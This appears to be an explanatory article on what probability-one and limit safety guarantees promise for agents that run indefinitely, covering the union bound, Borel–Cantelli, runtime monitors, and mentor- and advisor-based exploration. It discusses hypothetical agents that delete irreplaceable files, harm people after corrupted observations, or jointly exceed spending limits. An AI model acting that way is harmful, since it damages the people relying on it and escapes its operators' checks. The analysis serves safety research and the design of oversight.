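# What a probability-one guarantee means for an agent acting indefinitely

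## The different things a safety guarantee can promise

A safety guarantee for an autonomous agent is a mathematical statement that limits how often, or with what probability, the agent does something its designers have ruled out. Such statements come mainly from control theory and from safe reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error within set limits. Much of that work concerns tasks with a last step, but many agents, such as programs that answer customers or maintain servers, run until someone switches them off, with no end date set in advance. For these agents, "safe with probability one" can mean that the agent never does harm, or only that it eventually stops doing harm, with no limit on how much it does before then.

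### The agent and its run

A *violation* is an event that the safety requirement forbids. It may be recoverable, such as a double charge that the company refunds, or irreversible, such as the deletion of the only copy of a file. An *episode* is a bounded unit of the agent's work, such as a task or a session, and the *run* is the agent's whole, unending history. A run divides into steps, which can be as fine as single actions or as coarse as episodes. *Cumulative risk* is the probability of at least one violation up to a given time, or over the whole run.

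An agent service that handles 10,000 episodes a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a violation, produces on average one violation every hundred days. If the episodes are independent, the chance of at least one violation within a year is about 97 per cent.

The assumption that episodes are independent can fail, because agents can carry things over from one episode to the next. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on estimating whether an agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task, examines this carryover. An agent that starts over after every failure has to pass all the milestones in a row, while one that keeps its progress only has to retry the milestone it failed. With ten milestones and an even chance at each, the agent needs 2,046 tries on average if failures reset it and 20 if they don't, even though tests of single milestones would give the same results in both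 cases.

### Probability over an endless run

Mathematicians assign probabilities to sets of possible endless runs. A statement holds *almost surely*, or with probability one, when the set of runs where it is false has probability zero. That set can still contain runs. Velleman (2009) explains this with coin flips. Any one endless sequence of heads and tails has probability zero, yet some sequence has to come up. The impossible event is different because it is the empty set, which contains no sequences.

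The agent service behaves the same way. Its chance of a clean record through n episodes is 0.999999 to the power n, which is positive for every n but shrinks towards zero. An endless run with no violation therefore has probability zero, although it is still possible. Some philosophers would prefer to give every possible event a positive probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes this condition as controversial, and it needs infinitely small probabilities to work. Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that even those would not rescue it, but Howson (2019) rejects his proof in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*. Safety guarantees use standard probability theory, so they do not depend on this dispute.

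What the probability ranges over matters more in practice. A language model picks its words partly at random, so an agent can respond to the same request with different actions. The environment also varies in which requests arrive and which tools fail. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives the usual definition, which covers both kinds of variation. The probability is over the sequences of states and actions produced by the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and a model of its environment. It does not include doubt about whether the environment model is correct.

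When an agent learns, a safety guarantee may also have to account for the randomness of the learning process. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the average cost over starting states and random disturbances. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the learning process, where δ is a small number, every policy selected for use meets this limit. Because the limit applies to an average, a single session can still exceed it without violating the guarantee.

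A probability can also express uncertainty about which system the engineers have built. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) studies safety systems in which one component is simple enough to be "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail however long it operates. Because nobody can be sure that it is perfect, the assessor assigns a probability to its perfection. This uncertainty affects long-run risk differently from a known risk per episode. If engineers are 95 per cent confident that their agent can never commit a violation, and think that otherwise it has the agent service's one-in-a-million risk, the average risk per episode is five in a hundred million. A second agent might be known to have exactly that risk in every episode, independently. On any one day, each agent has a risk of about 0.05 per cent. Over the whole run,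 the possibly perfect agent has a 5 per cent chance of ever committing a violation, while the second agent will almost surely commit one.

### Never, finitely often, ever more rarely

Let N(T) be the number of steps with a violation among the first T steps. A run can follow any of these patterns:

- Violations never happen: N(T) is zero for every T.
- Violations happen finitely often: N(T) stops growing at some point.
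- Violations take up a vanishing share of the steps: N(T)/T tends to zero as T grows.

Each pattern implies the one below it. A count that stays at zero has stopped growing, and a count that stops at M makes up a share of at most M/T after T episodes, which tends to zero. Neither implication holds in reverse. An agent that commits a violation in each of its first 10,000 episodes and none afterwards has finitely many violations, but not zero. An agent that commits a violation in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on through the square numbers never stops committing them, but their share tends to zero. At 10,000 episodes a day, it has 100 violations after one day, or 1 per cent of episodes, and 1,000 after a hundred days, or 0.1 per cent.

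The agent service almost surely follows none of these patterns, because the share of its episodes with a violation settles at one in a million. Yet the square-number agent has more violations than the expected total for the agent service throughout the first trillion episodes, or about 274,000 years.

Research on learning agents includes results of all these kinds, though "violation" often means something else there. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, compare algorithms whose total violation over K episodes grows like the square root of K, stays bounded, or is zero. They measure violation as the amount by which a policy's expected cost exceeds a threshold, so individual episodes can still go badly when the violation is zero. Their bounded total also lets cautious episodes offset reckless ones, so a hundred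 episodes two units over the threshold and a hundred episodes two units under it add up to zero. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, count only the excesses, reasoning that harms such as mechanical stress in a power grid do not average out. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) uses a similar measure for the same reason.

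Research on performance also distinguishes a vanishing share of mistakes from a finite number of them. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, prove that an algorithm can have the best possible bound on regret, its total shortfall against the best policy, and still make infinitely many mistakes. They propose a stricter criterion that limits, with high probability, the number of mistakes of every size, but not when they happen. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an algorithm that meets this criterion can still use a very bad policy at some late but finite time.

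### The union bound

One inequality does most of the work in adding up risks. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities:

P(A or B or C or …) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + …

The sum of the events' probabilities includes each run once for every event that occurs in it, so a run with two of the events is counted twice. The sum can therefore be greater than the probability that at least one event occurs, but never less. This holds even if the events are not independent.

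For the agent service, the union bound puts the risk of a day's work at no more than 10,000 times one in a million, or 1 per cent. The exact risk is 0.995 per cent if the episodes are independent, 1 per cent if at most one episode a day can go wrong, and one in a million if a shared fault spoils either all of the day's episodes or none. The bound holds in every case, though it is very loose in the last. After a hundred days the sum reaches one and the bound is useless. The bound also applies to an infinite list of events, but it helps only if the risks are *summable*, meaning that their total is finite. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a finite total also ensures that violations almost surely stop.

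The union bound limits the chance that something goes wrong, but not how much goes wrong at once. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated fifty purchasing agents for a company that tolerates 250,000 dollars of exposure in a trading day. Each agent could place orders of up to 50,000 dollars, and a shared price alert prompted them all to buy at once. Every purchase passed its own check, but the checks did not limit the total, which could grow with the number of agents. The fleet exceeded the company's limit in all 300 simulated runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average, and 48 times with a thousand agents.

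### Six guarantees

In the table, V(t) is the event that step t contains a violation, E(k) is the event that episode k contains one, and S(t) is some statement about the agent at step t. The numbers p and δ are small probabilities fixed in advance.

| Guarantee | Formula | One thing it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | P(N(T)/T → 0) = 1, or the stronger P(N(T) stops growing) = 1 | A million violations first |
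| Whole-run | P(V(1) or V(2) or …) = 0 | Harm that the definition of a violation leaves out |
| Per-episode | P(E(k)) ≤ p for every k | A violation, almost surely, some day |
| Finite-horizon | P(V(1) or … or V(T)) ≤ δ | Anything at all after step T |
| Lifetime budget | P(V(1) or V(2) or …) ≤ δ, from step risks that add up to at most δ | Spending the entire risk on one irreversible action on the first day |
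| All-times | P(S(t) is true for every t) ≥ 1 − δ | Violations, if S(t) concerns something else, such as an estimate of their rate |

If S(t) is the statement "no violation so far", the all-times bound and the lifetime budget set the same limit. Usually S(t) is a weaker condition. For example, one of the algorithms of Liu and colleagues keeps the expected cost under its threshold in all K episodes at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, but the actual cost of an episode may still exceed the threshold. A formula in *CENTRY* (2026), a model for monitoring AI risk, has the finite-horizon form and covers only the next T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system's risk stays under a budget plus an error term at each of those steps.

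### Constraints that are not interchangeable

Wachi and colleagues collect seven ways to write the safety constraint in safe reinforcement learning. Some limit the expected value of the total cost of an episode, the number of visits to unsafe states, or the cost at each step. A "joint chance constraint" limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state. The rest require a limit on the total cost, or on the cost at every step, to hold with probability one.

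Some of these guarantees imply others. By the union bound, the probability of any violation in an episode is at most the expected number of violations. Keeping the expected number below a limit therefore keeps the probability below it too, though this may be stricter than necessary. A limit on the probability does not imply the same limit on the expected number. Suppose two agents work in episodes of 100 steps. Agent A has a 1 per cent chance in each episode of committing a violation at every step, and otherwise commits none. Agent B commits exactly one violation in every episode. Both average one violation per episode, so they meet or fail any limit on the expected number together. Only A meets a 5 per cent limit on the probability of any violation. If the requirement is instead at most one violation per episode with probability one, B meets it and A does not.

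An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how the type of guarantee changes the optimal policy. Each move to the left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage. If damage must stay at or below five with probability one, the best policy is to go left exactly five times and then turn right. If only expected damage is capped at five, the best policy is to go left with probability 5/6 at each step. The average damage is still five, but a third of the episodes exceed that, and about one in 38 reaches twenty or more.

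The same difference arises in robotics. The training method of Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, originally handled only limits on expected cumulative cost. They extended it because a requirement such as collision avoidance is more naturally expressed as a limit on the probability of a collision during an episode. They note that a well-chosen cost limit can imply the probability limit, but that the two are not equivalent.

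All seven formulations in the survey cover an episode of fixed length, and they give very different guarantees when extended to an endless sequence of episodes. If each episode has probability zero of containing a violation, then by the union bound so does the whole run. If each episode's risk is only known to be at most one in a million, the bounds add up to infinity, and the risk over the whole run could be anything from zero to one.

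## Why "eventually safe with probability one" allows any number of violations first

The stronger form of limit guarantee means that violations almost surely stop, but it does not specify when. Proofs of such guarantees often use the Borel–Cantelli lemma.

### The Borel–Cantelli lemma

Let p(k) be the probability of a violation at step k. By the first Borel–Cantelli lemma, if the sum p(1) + p(2) + p(3) + … is finite, only finitely many steps contain a violation, with probability one.

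The probability of a violation at or after step n is at most p(n) + p(n+1) + …, by the union bound. Because the total over all steps is finite, this remainder shrinks to zero as n grows. A run with infinitely many violations has one at or after step n for every n, so the probability of such a run is no greater than any of these remainders and must be zero. The proof does not require the steps to be independent.

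If the step risks have a finite total, that total is also the expected number of violations in a run, so an agent whose step risks add up to two commits two violations on average. For this reason, Estrada, Högele and Steinicke (2023), in *On the tradeoff between almost sure error tolerance and mean deviation frequency*, call it suboptimal to conclude only that the number of violations is finite with probability one. They also distinguish the number of violations from the time of the last one, about which the classical lemma gives no information. Three violations could occur at steps 1, 2 and 3, or at steps 1, 2 and ten billion. Violations end in every run that has finitely many of them, but there may be no single step by which they have ended in all runs.

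### An example with exact numbers

Suppose violations are independent and have probability 1/k² at step k, starting from k = 2. The chance of getting through steps n to m without one is the product of the terms 1 − 1/k², each of which equals (k−1)(k+1)/k². Almost everything in the product cancels, leaving

P(no violation from step n to step m) = (n−1)/n × (m+1)/m.

As m grows, the second factor tends to one. The chance of no violation from step n onward is therefore (n−1)/n, and the chance of at least one is 1/n. With n = 2, half of all runs never contain a violation, which would be impossible if the risk stayed constant. The expected number of violations is 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 − 1, or about 0.645.

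Despite these numbers, the mean time of the last violation is infinite. If a run without violations counts as zero, the mean is the sum, over every n from one onward, of the chance that the last violation comes at step n or later. That sum is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit. A small number of runs with very late violations make the mean infinite. Among runs that have a violation at or after step n, half also have one at or after step 2n, whether n is a hundred or a hundred million.

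The step risks alone do not determine how late the last violation comes. Suppose a second agent draws one random number between zero and one before it starts, and commits a violation at step k whenever that number is below 1/k². It has the same step risks and expected number of violations as the first agent. But any violations form an unbroken block starting at step 2, three quarters of its runs have none, and the mean time of the last violation is only about 0.9. The Borel–Cantelli lemma gives the same result for both agents.

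This difficulty disappears when the risks shrink faster. Estrada and colleagues show that if the risk at step k is at most a constant times 1/k^q, with q greater than two, the mean time of the last violation is finite, however the steps depend on one another. For example, with a risk of 1/k³ from step 2, the mean is at most 0.645. The independent agent with risk 1/k² has q equal to two, which is the boundary of this condition.

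A deterministic agent can satisfy the limit guarantee after any finite number of violations. If it commits a violation at each of its first M steps and never again, its step risks add up to M, which is finite, so it meets the guarantee however large M is. At 10,000 episodes a day, an agent with M equal to 36.5 million would do harm in every episode for ten years and still satisfy the guarantee.

For some irreversible violations, every agent meets the guarantee. An agent can delete the only copy of a particular file only once, so even an agent that deletes it on the first day makes a finite number of such deletions.

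### Why no finite record can settle the matter

A monitor is a program that watches a system and checks its behaviour against a requirement. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) studies what a monitor can conclude when it sees only the beginning of an unending run. The paper calls a beginning definitive if nothing that happens later can change the answer. For example, one bad state refutes "the bad state never occurs", and one good state confirms "a good state eventually occurs".

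No finite record can settle whether violations eventually stop. However many violations a record contains, the run meets the requirement if none follow and fails it if every later step contains one. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, calls a record "ugly" if no further observation can ever produce a verdict. Its table of common requirements lists "from some point on, always p" as one that a monitor can neither confirm nor refute. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) makes the same point about the opposite requirement, that something happens infinitely often.

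Engineers cannot tell whether an agent meets the limit guarantee by running many copies of it for a fixed number of steps. Suppose one agent has an independent violation risk of 1/k² at each step k from the second onward. Another has the same risks through step one million, then an independent risk of 1/k at each later step. The first agent meets the guarantee. The second almost surely commits infinitely many violations, by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, because its violations are independent and its risks have an infinite sum. The two agents have identical risks for the first million steps, so engineers cannot distinguish them with tests of that length, however many they run.

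Engineers can learn about a limit guarantee from test data only if they assume something that connects early steps to later ones. For example, if they assume that violations are independent and equally likely at every step, a single violation refutes the guarantee, because it shows that the risk is above zero at every step.

Changing any finite stretch of behaviour does not affect whether violations eventually stop, which makes eventual safety a tail event. By Kolmogorov's zero–one law, a tail event has probability either zero or one when the steps are independent. An agent with independent violations therefore cannot have a 90 per cent chance of eventually becoming safe. For such an agent, a guarantee of eventual safety with probability one is no stronger than a guarantee with any probability above zero.

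### Long-run averages and streaks of violations

The weaker limit guarantee concerns N(T)/T, the share of the first T steps that contain a violation. If each step independently has the same probability p > 0 of a violation, this share almost surely converges to p by the strong law of large numbers. An agent with p = 0.01 averages one violation per hundred steps in the long run.

The same agent will almost surely produce streaks of consecutive violations of every finite length. For any length k, the run can be divided into blocks of k steps. Each block consists entirely of violations with probability p^k, which is small but positive. The chance that none of the first m blocks does is (1 − p^k)^m, which tends to zero as m grows, so a streak of length k almost surely occurs. Since there are countably many lengths, the union bound shows that the probability of missing any of them is also zero.

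The longest of these streaks grows slowly with the number of steps. Among the first n steps, a streak of k violations could start at n − k + 1 places, so the expected number of places where one does start is (n − k + 1) × p^k. For p = 0.01 and a million steps, that is about 100 for streaks of two, one for streaks of three and 0.01 for streaks of four. The longest streak should therefore be around three. *Why should one expect to find long runs of (non)-Ramanujan primes?* (2012) uses this count to explain the general estimate of log n / log(1/p). The precise result is the Erdős–Rényi law, which *An Alternative Proof of an Erdős-Rényi Law for the Longest Consecutive Monotone* (2026) extends from coin tosses to random permutations.

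At 10,000 steps a day, an agent with p = 0.01 takes about 101 days on average to reach its first streak of three, and about 28 years to reach its first streak of four. A service a hundred times larger would reach its first streak of four in about 101 days on average. This matters if the harm builds up, as when a customer can absorb one wrong charge but not four in a row.

If violations are not independent, an agent can have a good long-run average and still have much longer streaks of violations. Suppose an agent commits one violation at step 2, two in a row starting at step 4, three in a row starting at step 8, and in general j in a row starting at step 2^j. Just before step 1,048,576, it has committed 190 violations, about 0.018 per cent of its steps, and its latest streak was 19 steps long. The share of violations tends to zero while the streaks grow without limit. This agent has a better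 long-run average than the one with p = 0.01, but its worst periods are far longer.

### What makes a limit guarantee useful

If the step risks add up to at most C, the expected number of violations is at most C, and by Markov's inequality the chance of ten or more is at most C/10. For the agent with risk 1/k², that gives 6.5 per cent. This bound is crude when the risks shrink quickly. *Moment estimates in the first Borel-Cantelli Lemma with applications to mean deviation* (2022) calls the lack of sharper bounds a "somewhat surprising gap in the literature" and derives them from how fast the risks shrink. If the step risks fall exponentially, for example, the chance of k or more violations falls almost as fast. Estrada and colleagues extend this work to the time of the last violation.

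A bound on the number of violations does not limit how late they can occur. An agent with a single risky step has the same expected number of violations whether that step is the fifth or the five-billionth. To know when the agent becomes safe, an operator needs a step after which, with a stated probability, no more violations occur. The agent with independent risk 1/k² has a 99 per cent chance of committing no violation from step 100 onward, but that chance does not reach 99.9999 per cent until step one million. If the risk at step k were 2^−k instead, it would reach 99.9999 per cent by step 21.

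Such dates come from knowing how quickly the remaining risk shrinks. The classical first Borel-Cantelli lemma assumes only that the step risks have a finite total. *On the Borel-Cantelli Lemmas, the Erdős-Rényi Theorem, and the Kochen-Stone Theorem* (2020) gives a version that also assumes a known rate at which the partial sums approach that total.

Guarantees about long-run averages also need a convergence rate. For independent violations with constant probability p, the chance that the observed violation rate after n steps differs from p by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−nε²/2), a bound of the kind that Estrada and colleagues use to illustrate their method. For ε = 0.005, these bounds add up to about 0.12 per cent over all steps from 1.5 million onward. An agent with a violation rate of 1 per cent therefore has at least a 99.8 per cent chance that its observed rate stays between 0.5 and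 1.5 per cent from then on. Halving the tolerance to a quarter of a percentage point moves the starting point to about step 6.4 million. The title of their paper refers to this tradeoff, in which the last breach may come later when the tolerance is tighter.

A date or a count also makes a requirement possible to refute. A violation at step 1,001 refutes "no violation after step 1,000", and a sixth violation refutes "at most five violations". If the guarantee allows a small probability of failure, one such run isn't enough to refute it, and engineers have to check how often such runs occur among many.

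### The same complaint in the philosophy of induction

Philosophers have argued about a similar guarantee since the 1930s. David Hume had objected that no argument can establish that the future will resemble the past without assuming it. Reichenbach, in *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, accepts this and tries to show that induction is still the best bet. He compares it to operating on a gravely ill patient when the doctor doesn't know whether the operation will work, but knows that nothing else could. The operation is justified even though nobody can promise success.

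For Reichenbach, the aim of induction is to find the limit of a frequency. His method is to take the frequency observed so far as the estimate of the limit and revise it as more observations arrive. Philosophers now call this the "straight rule". In Briesen's example from *In Defence of Science*, 800 of 1,000 people who eat death cap mushrooms die, so the straight rule puts the limiting death rate at 0.8. No method can find a limit if none exists, but if one does, the straight rule's estimates must eventually come close to it and stay there.

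The defence has the same weakness as every pure limit guarantee. As Briesen acknowledges, after any number of observations the estimate may still be as far from the limit as possible. Rudolf Carnap, in *On Inductive Logic* (1945), pointed out that infinitely many other rules converge to the same limit, including Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of violations and two to the number of trials. After 3 violations in 300 trials, the straight rule estimates a rate of 1 per cent and Laplace's rule about 1.3 per cent. A much worse rule, which answers "99 per cent" for the first billion trials whatever the evidence and then follows the straight rule, would also converge to that limit.

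Reichenbach knew that adding a correction that shrinks to zero leaves the limit unchanged. He preferred to add none because he thought this carried the smallest risk, but he did not consider the choice very important. He answered the worry about the long run by appealing to a "practical limit", meaning convergence early enough for people to observe. That helps if convergence does come early, but the argument does not show that it will.

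Another response is to restrict the rules themselves. *On Vindicating Induction*, a paper Cambridge University Press put online in 2022, defends the straight rule by adding further conditions. One is linguistic invariance, which requires the estimate to stay the same when the same evidence is described in different words. Laplace's rule violates this condition. If an engineer splits "no violation" into "fast and clean" and "slow and clean", the rule adds three to the number of trials instead of two, and the estimated violation rate changes slightly. A condition like this applies from the first observation, so it constrains the short run, but it cannot make the observed frequency settle any sooner.

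Lin gives a stronger reply in *Convergence to the Truth*, recommending that we demand the strongest kind of convergence the problem allows. His example is an investigator who observes ravens one at a time to find out whether all ravens are black, assuming that any counterexample would eventually turn up. Ideally, the investigator's method would converge *uniformly*, meaning that after some fixed number of observations it would be right in every possible world. No method can achieve this, because the first nonblack raven may come later than any fixed number. *Pointwise* convergence, which lets the number differ from world to world, is achievable, but it allows any answers at all before that number is reached.

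Lin's solution is to add stability, which means that once the method reaches the truth, it must never abandon it. Stability and convergence both concern more than the present moment, but together they rule out answering "not all ravens are black" after seeing only black ones. Suppose a method gives that answer after ten black ravens. In any world where a white raven appears later, the answer is already true, so the method has to keep giving it. But the white raven may be arbitrarily far off, and until it appears, the evidence is the same as in a world where all ravens are black. In that world, the method would therefore give the wrong answer forever and never converge.

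The same method works for a safety guarantee. Suppose the step risks add up to at most C and the risk never rises from one step to the next. Each of the first k risks is then at least p(k), the risk at step k, so k × p(k) is at most C and p(k) is at most C/k. With C = 1, the risk at step 1,000 is at most 0.1 per cent. This bound requires both conditions. It barely limits the risk at the earliest steps, so an operator who cares about the first day still needs a separate limit for it.

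Kelly, in *Reichenbach, induction, and discovery*, reports that Reichenbach's defence has almost no philosophical following today, although it inspired formal learning theory. Even a successful defence would apply only partly to safety, because correcting a false belief removes it, but an agent that stops deleting files does not restore the ones it has deleted. The comparison with the patient is also imperfect. Briesen points out that in a world without regularities, suspending judgement would be better than induction, and that only the practical need to make predictions justifies ignoring this option. An agent's operator often has no such need and can leave the agent switched off until someone supplies a date.

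## What limit guarantees for learning agents leave open

A learning agent often has to try an action to find out its effects. If some actions do permanent damage, the agent may have to take them to meet a guarantee that it will eventually act well.

### Asymptotic optimality

A reinforcement learning agent chooses actions, receives a reward after each one and tries to collect as much reward as it can. The *value* of a policy at a given step is its expected total future reward, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between zero and one. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study two limit guarantees about value. Let G(t) be the best achievable value at step t minus the agent's own value.

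- *Strong asymptotic optimality*: G(t) tends to zero almost surely, in every environment with computable probabilities.
- *Weak asymptotic optimality*: the average of G(1), …, G(t) tends to zero almost surely, in every such environment.

Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each step. One pays out with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. If the agent is strongly optimal, its probability of pressing the better button must tend to one. If it is weakly optimal, only the share of its presses that are on the better button must tend to one. An agent that presses the worse button only at square-numbered steps therefore meets the weak standard but not the strong one.

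Both definitions measure the gap from the agent's current position, so they don't count what the agent has already lost. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of a trap. Action a earns a reward of 1 at every step, while action b moves the agent to a state where every reward is 0 forever. If the agent takes b at the first step, no policy can do any better from there, so the gap is zero at every later step and the agent counts as optimal. A second environment swaps the two actions, and an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't be sure of avoiding the trap.

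### Why the agent has to try everything

Cohen and colleagues prove that asymptotic optimality drives agents into traps if the agent's value in the true environment never approaches the maximum of 1, an assumption they call No Heaven. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any given event almost surely either happens or becomes inaccessible.

An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation from which a fixed plan of k steps would cause the event with probability greater than some fixed ε > 0. If the event is the agent's destruction, either it happens or there comes a time after which the agent has no recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second condition incapacitated, since an advanced agent acting in the real world would normally have such opportunities. The theorem also applies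 to violations, so an agent that keeps having the chance to delete the only copy of a file will almost surely delete it.

The proof shows that the agent must try every plan infinitely often. Suppose it tries some one-step plan three times and then never again, although the situation keeps recurring. A second environment could match the real one until the fourth try and give the maximum reward forever afterwards. Because the agent never makes a fourth try, it has the same experience in both environments. In the second, a value of 1 is available every time the situation recurs, but the agent's own value stays below 1 by the No Heaven assumption. The gap does not tend to zero, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any finite number of tries, and induction extends it to longer plans.

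An agent that keeps trying everything forever will eventually be destroyed, because small risks accumulate over repeated tries. If each try has at least a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving a million tries is at most 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving ten million is less than 0.005 per cent.

The No Heaven assumption matters because an agent that already earns nearly the maximum has little to gain from exploring further. The assumption still allows maximal rewards infinitely often, as long as they don't fill most of the period the agent plans for. Cohen and colleagues note that the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time try everything even without this assumption. For weakly optimal agents, they prove a slightly weaker result about situations that take up a positive share of steps in the long run.

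The theorem's practical importance depends on its requirement that the agent do well in *every* computable environment. The imagined environment pays out on the fourth try for no reason, and the proof would not apply to an agent that could rule out such environments. A commenter on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen's post about the paper, raised this point and noted that the requirement covers universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow. Cohen answered that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. This description of the trade-off seems right, but it is a weaker claim than the theorem, under which destruction or incapacity is almost certain.

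Another commenter asked why designers shouldn't use a Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected reward according to its own beliefs. Such an agent can stop exploring. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that this step never comes. Trying the uncertain action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed try at step 100, the agent believes there is only a 1 in 103 chance that the reward will ever become 1. The expected value of another try is then below 0.46, so the agent stops trying. Cohen objects that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its initial beliefs, and that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some set of them.

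### Leaving exploration to a mentor

In the post, Cohen says that exploration isn't safe and advises having a person or some other trusted entity do it for the agent. The paper builds this advice into an idealised agent called Mentee. Mentee begins with probabilities for the possible environments and for its mentor's possible policies. At each step it estimates how much its beliefs would change if the mentor took over for a while, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise it takes the action it expects to earn the most reward.

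With probability one, the probability that Mentee hands control to its mentor tends to zero, and so does any shortfall of its value below the mentor's. Both guarantees hold because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. When little remains to learn from the mentor, Mentee can accurately predict how much reward the mentor would get, and it changes course if it is getting less. The proof assumes that Mentee plans over a bounded horizon and that the possibilities it considers include the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

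These are still limit guarantees, so they give no time by which Mentee matches its mentor and no maximum number of handovers. They also compare Mentee with its mentor from Mentee's current position, so a Mentee stuck in a trap only has to do as well as the mentor would in the same trap. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee is not safe overall. Its exploration is as safe as its mentor, but it could generalise badly and destroy itself while acting on its own.

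Mentee was tested in a simulated ten-by-ten grid with reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. The mentor never made a fatal mistake, so the result doesn't show how Mentee would do with a fallible one.

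### Random faults and delegation to an advisor

Cohen argues in *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* that even an agent that learns human values correctly may not be safe for its whole lifetime with probability one. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince such an agent that people were better off dead, and there is a tiny but positive probability that cosmic rays would produce that sequence by flipping bits in the computer's memory. Cohen thinks the agent can still be safe in the limit, because the long-run share of flipped bits settles at a low rate that a competent learner should be able to handle.

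A low long-run fault rate isn't quite enough, because independent faults produce streaks of every length. Suppose each observation has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corruption, and five corrupted observations in a row would always make the agent do harm. Such streaks almost surely recur forever, and the agent does harm each time. The agent also has to become harder to mislead as it learns. A commenter on the post expected that it would, since an agent with more data should need more contrary data to change its mind.

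Suppose that harm at step t requires a streak as long as the number of digits in t. The risk is then at most one in a million at each of steps 1 to 9, one in a trillion at each of steps 10 to 99, and so on. These risks add up to about nine in a million. The Borel–Cantelli lemma then implies that the harm almost surely stops, and the union bound puts the chance of any harm over the whole run below one in 100,000. So although the cosmic-ray argument rules out a risk of exactly zero, the total risk can still be very small.

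Kosoy replied to Cohen that delegative reinforcement learning is "safe not just asymptotically". In this method, the agent can either act itself or delegate the step to an advisor, whose action then affects the environment in the same way. Kosoy makes these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor, and one of them is true.
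- The advisor never takes an action that reduces the value achievable in the long run.
- In every state, the advisor has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is optimal for an agent planning far enough ahead.

The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. It delegates to the advisor whenever at least one remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor has no chance of taking the action the agent intends to take.

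Kosoy's theorem bounds the agent's *regret*, which here means how far its expected value, measured from the first step, falls short of the best policy's. An agent that entered the trap at the start of the two-action example would lose the full value of 1, so a small regret bound makes that unlikely. The bound shrinks as the planning horizon grows. A horizon 10,000 times longer cuts the bound on the lost share of value to a tenth, while the number of delegations grows roughly tenfold.

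Traps far in the future barely affect regret, because the agent discounts distant rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9999 per step, an agent that enters a trap at step 100,000 loses less than 0.005 per cent of the total value. The delegation rule protects against these late traps. While the true hypothesis remains under consideration, the agent only takes actions that the advisor might take, which are safe by assumption, so it can go wrong only after discarding the true hypothesis. If there are N hypotheses, equally likely at the start, the agent can discard at most N − 1 before one is left, and each has a probability below η when discarded. The chance of ever discarding the true hypothesis is therefore below (N − 1)η. With ten hypotheses and η at one in 10,000, that is less than 0.1 per cent over the entire run.

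Kosoy's reply therefore holds under these assumptions, though most of the safety comes from the advisor. Cohen made a similar point in the exchange by asking whether the agent takes an action only after seeing the human take it in the same state. Kosoy answered that the agent doesn't need to have seen this, because its hypotheses let it generalise from one state to another. The operator also has to choose the method's settings for a particular planning horizon, and choose them again to make the agent plan further ahead.

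An advisor who never makes an irreversible mistake is hard to find. For advisors who lose long-term value slowly, Kosoy suggested keeping the agent's policy statistically close to the advisor's. Developers of language models use a similar constraint to keep a model close to one trained only to predict text. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, show that this kind of constraint can fail when the policy the agent must stay close to is a learned prediction of how someone would act.

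Another commenter on Cohen's post proposed guaranteeing that, by step T, the agent is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ shrinks as T grows. The commenter doubted that such bounds were possible in fully general environments, but expected them to be possible in simpler ones where the next state depends only on the current state and action.

### Counting mistakes

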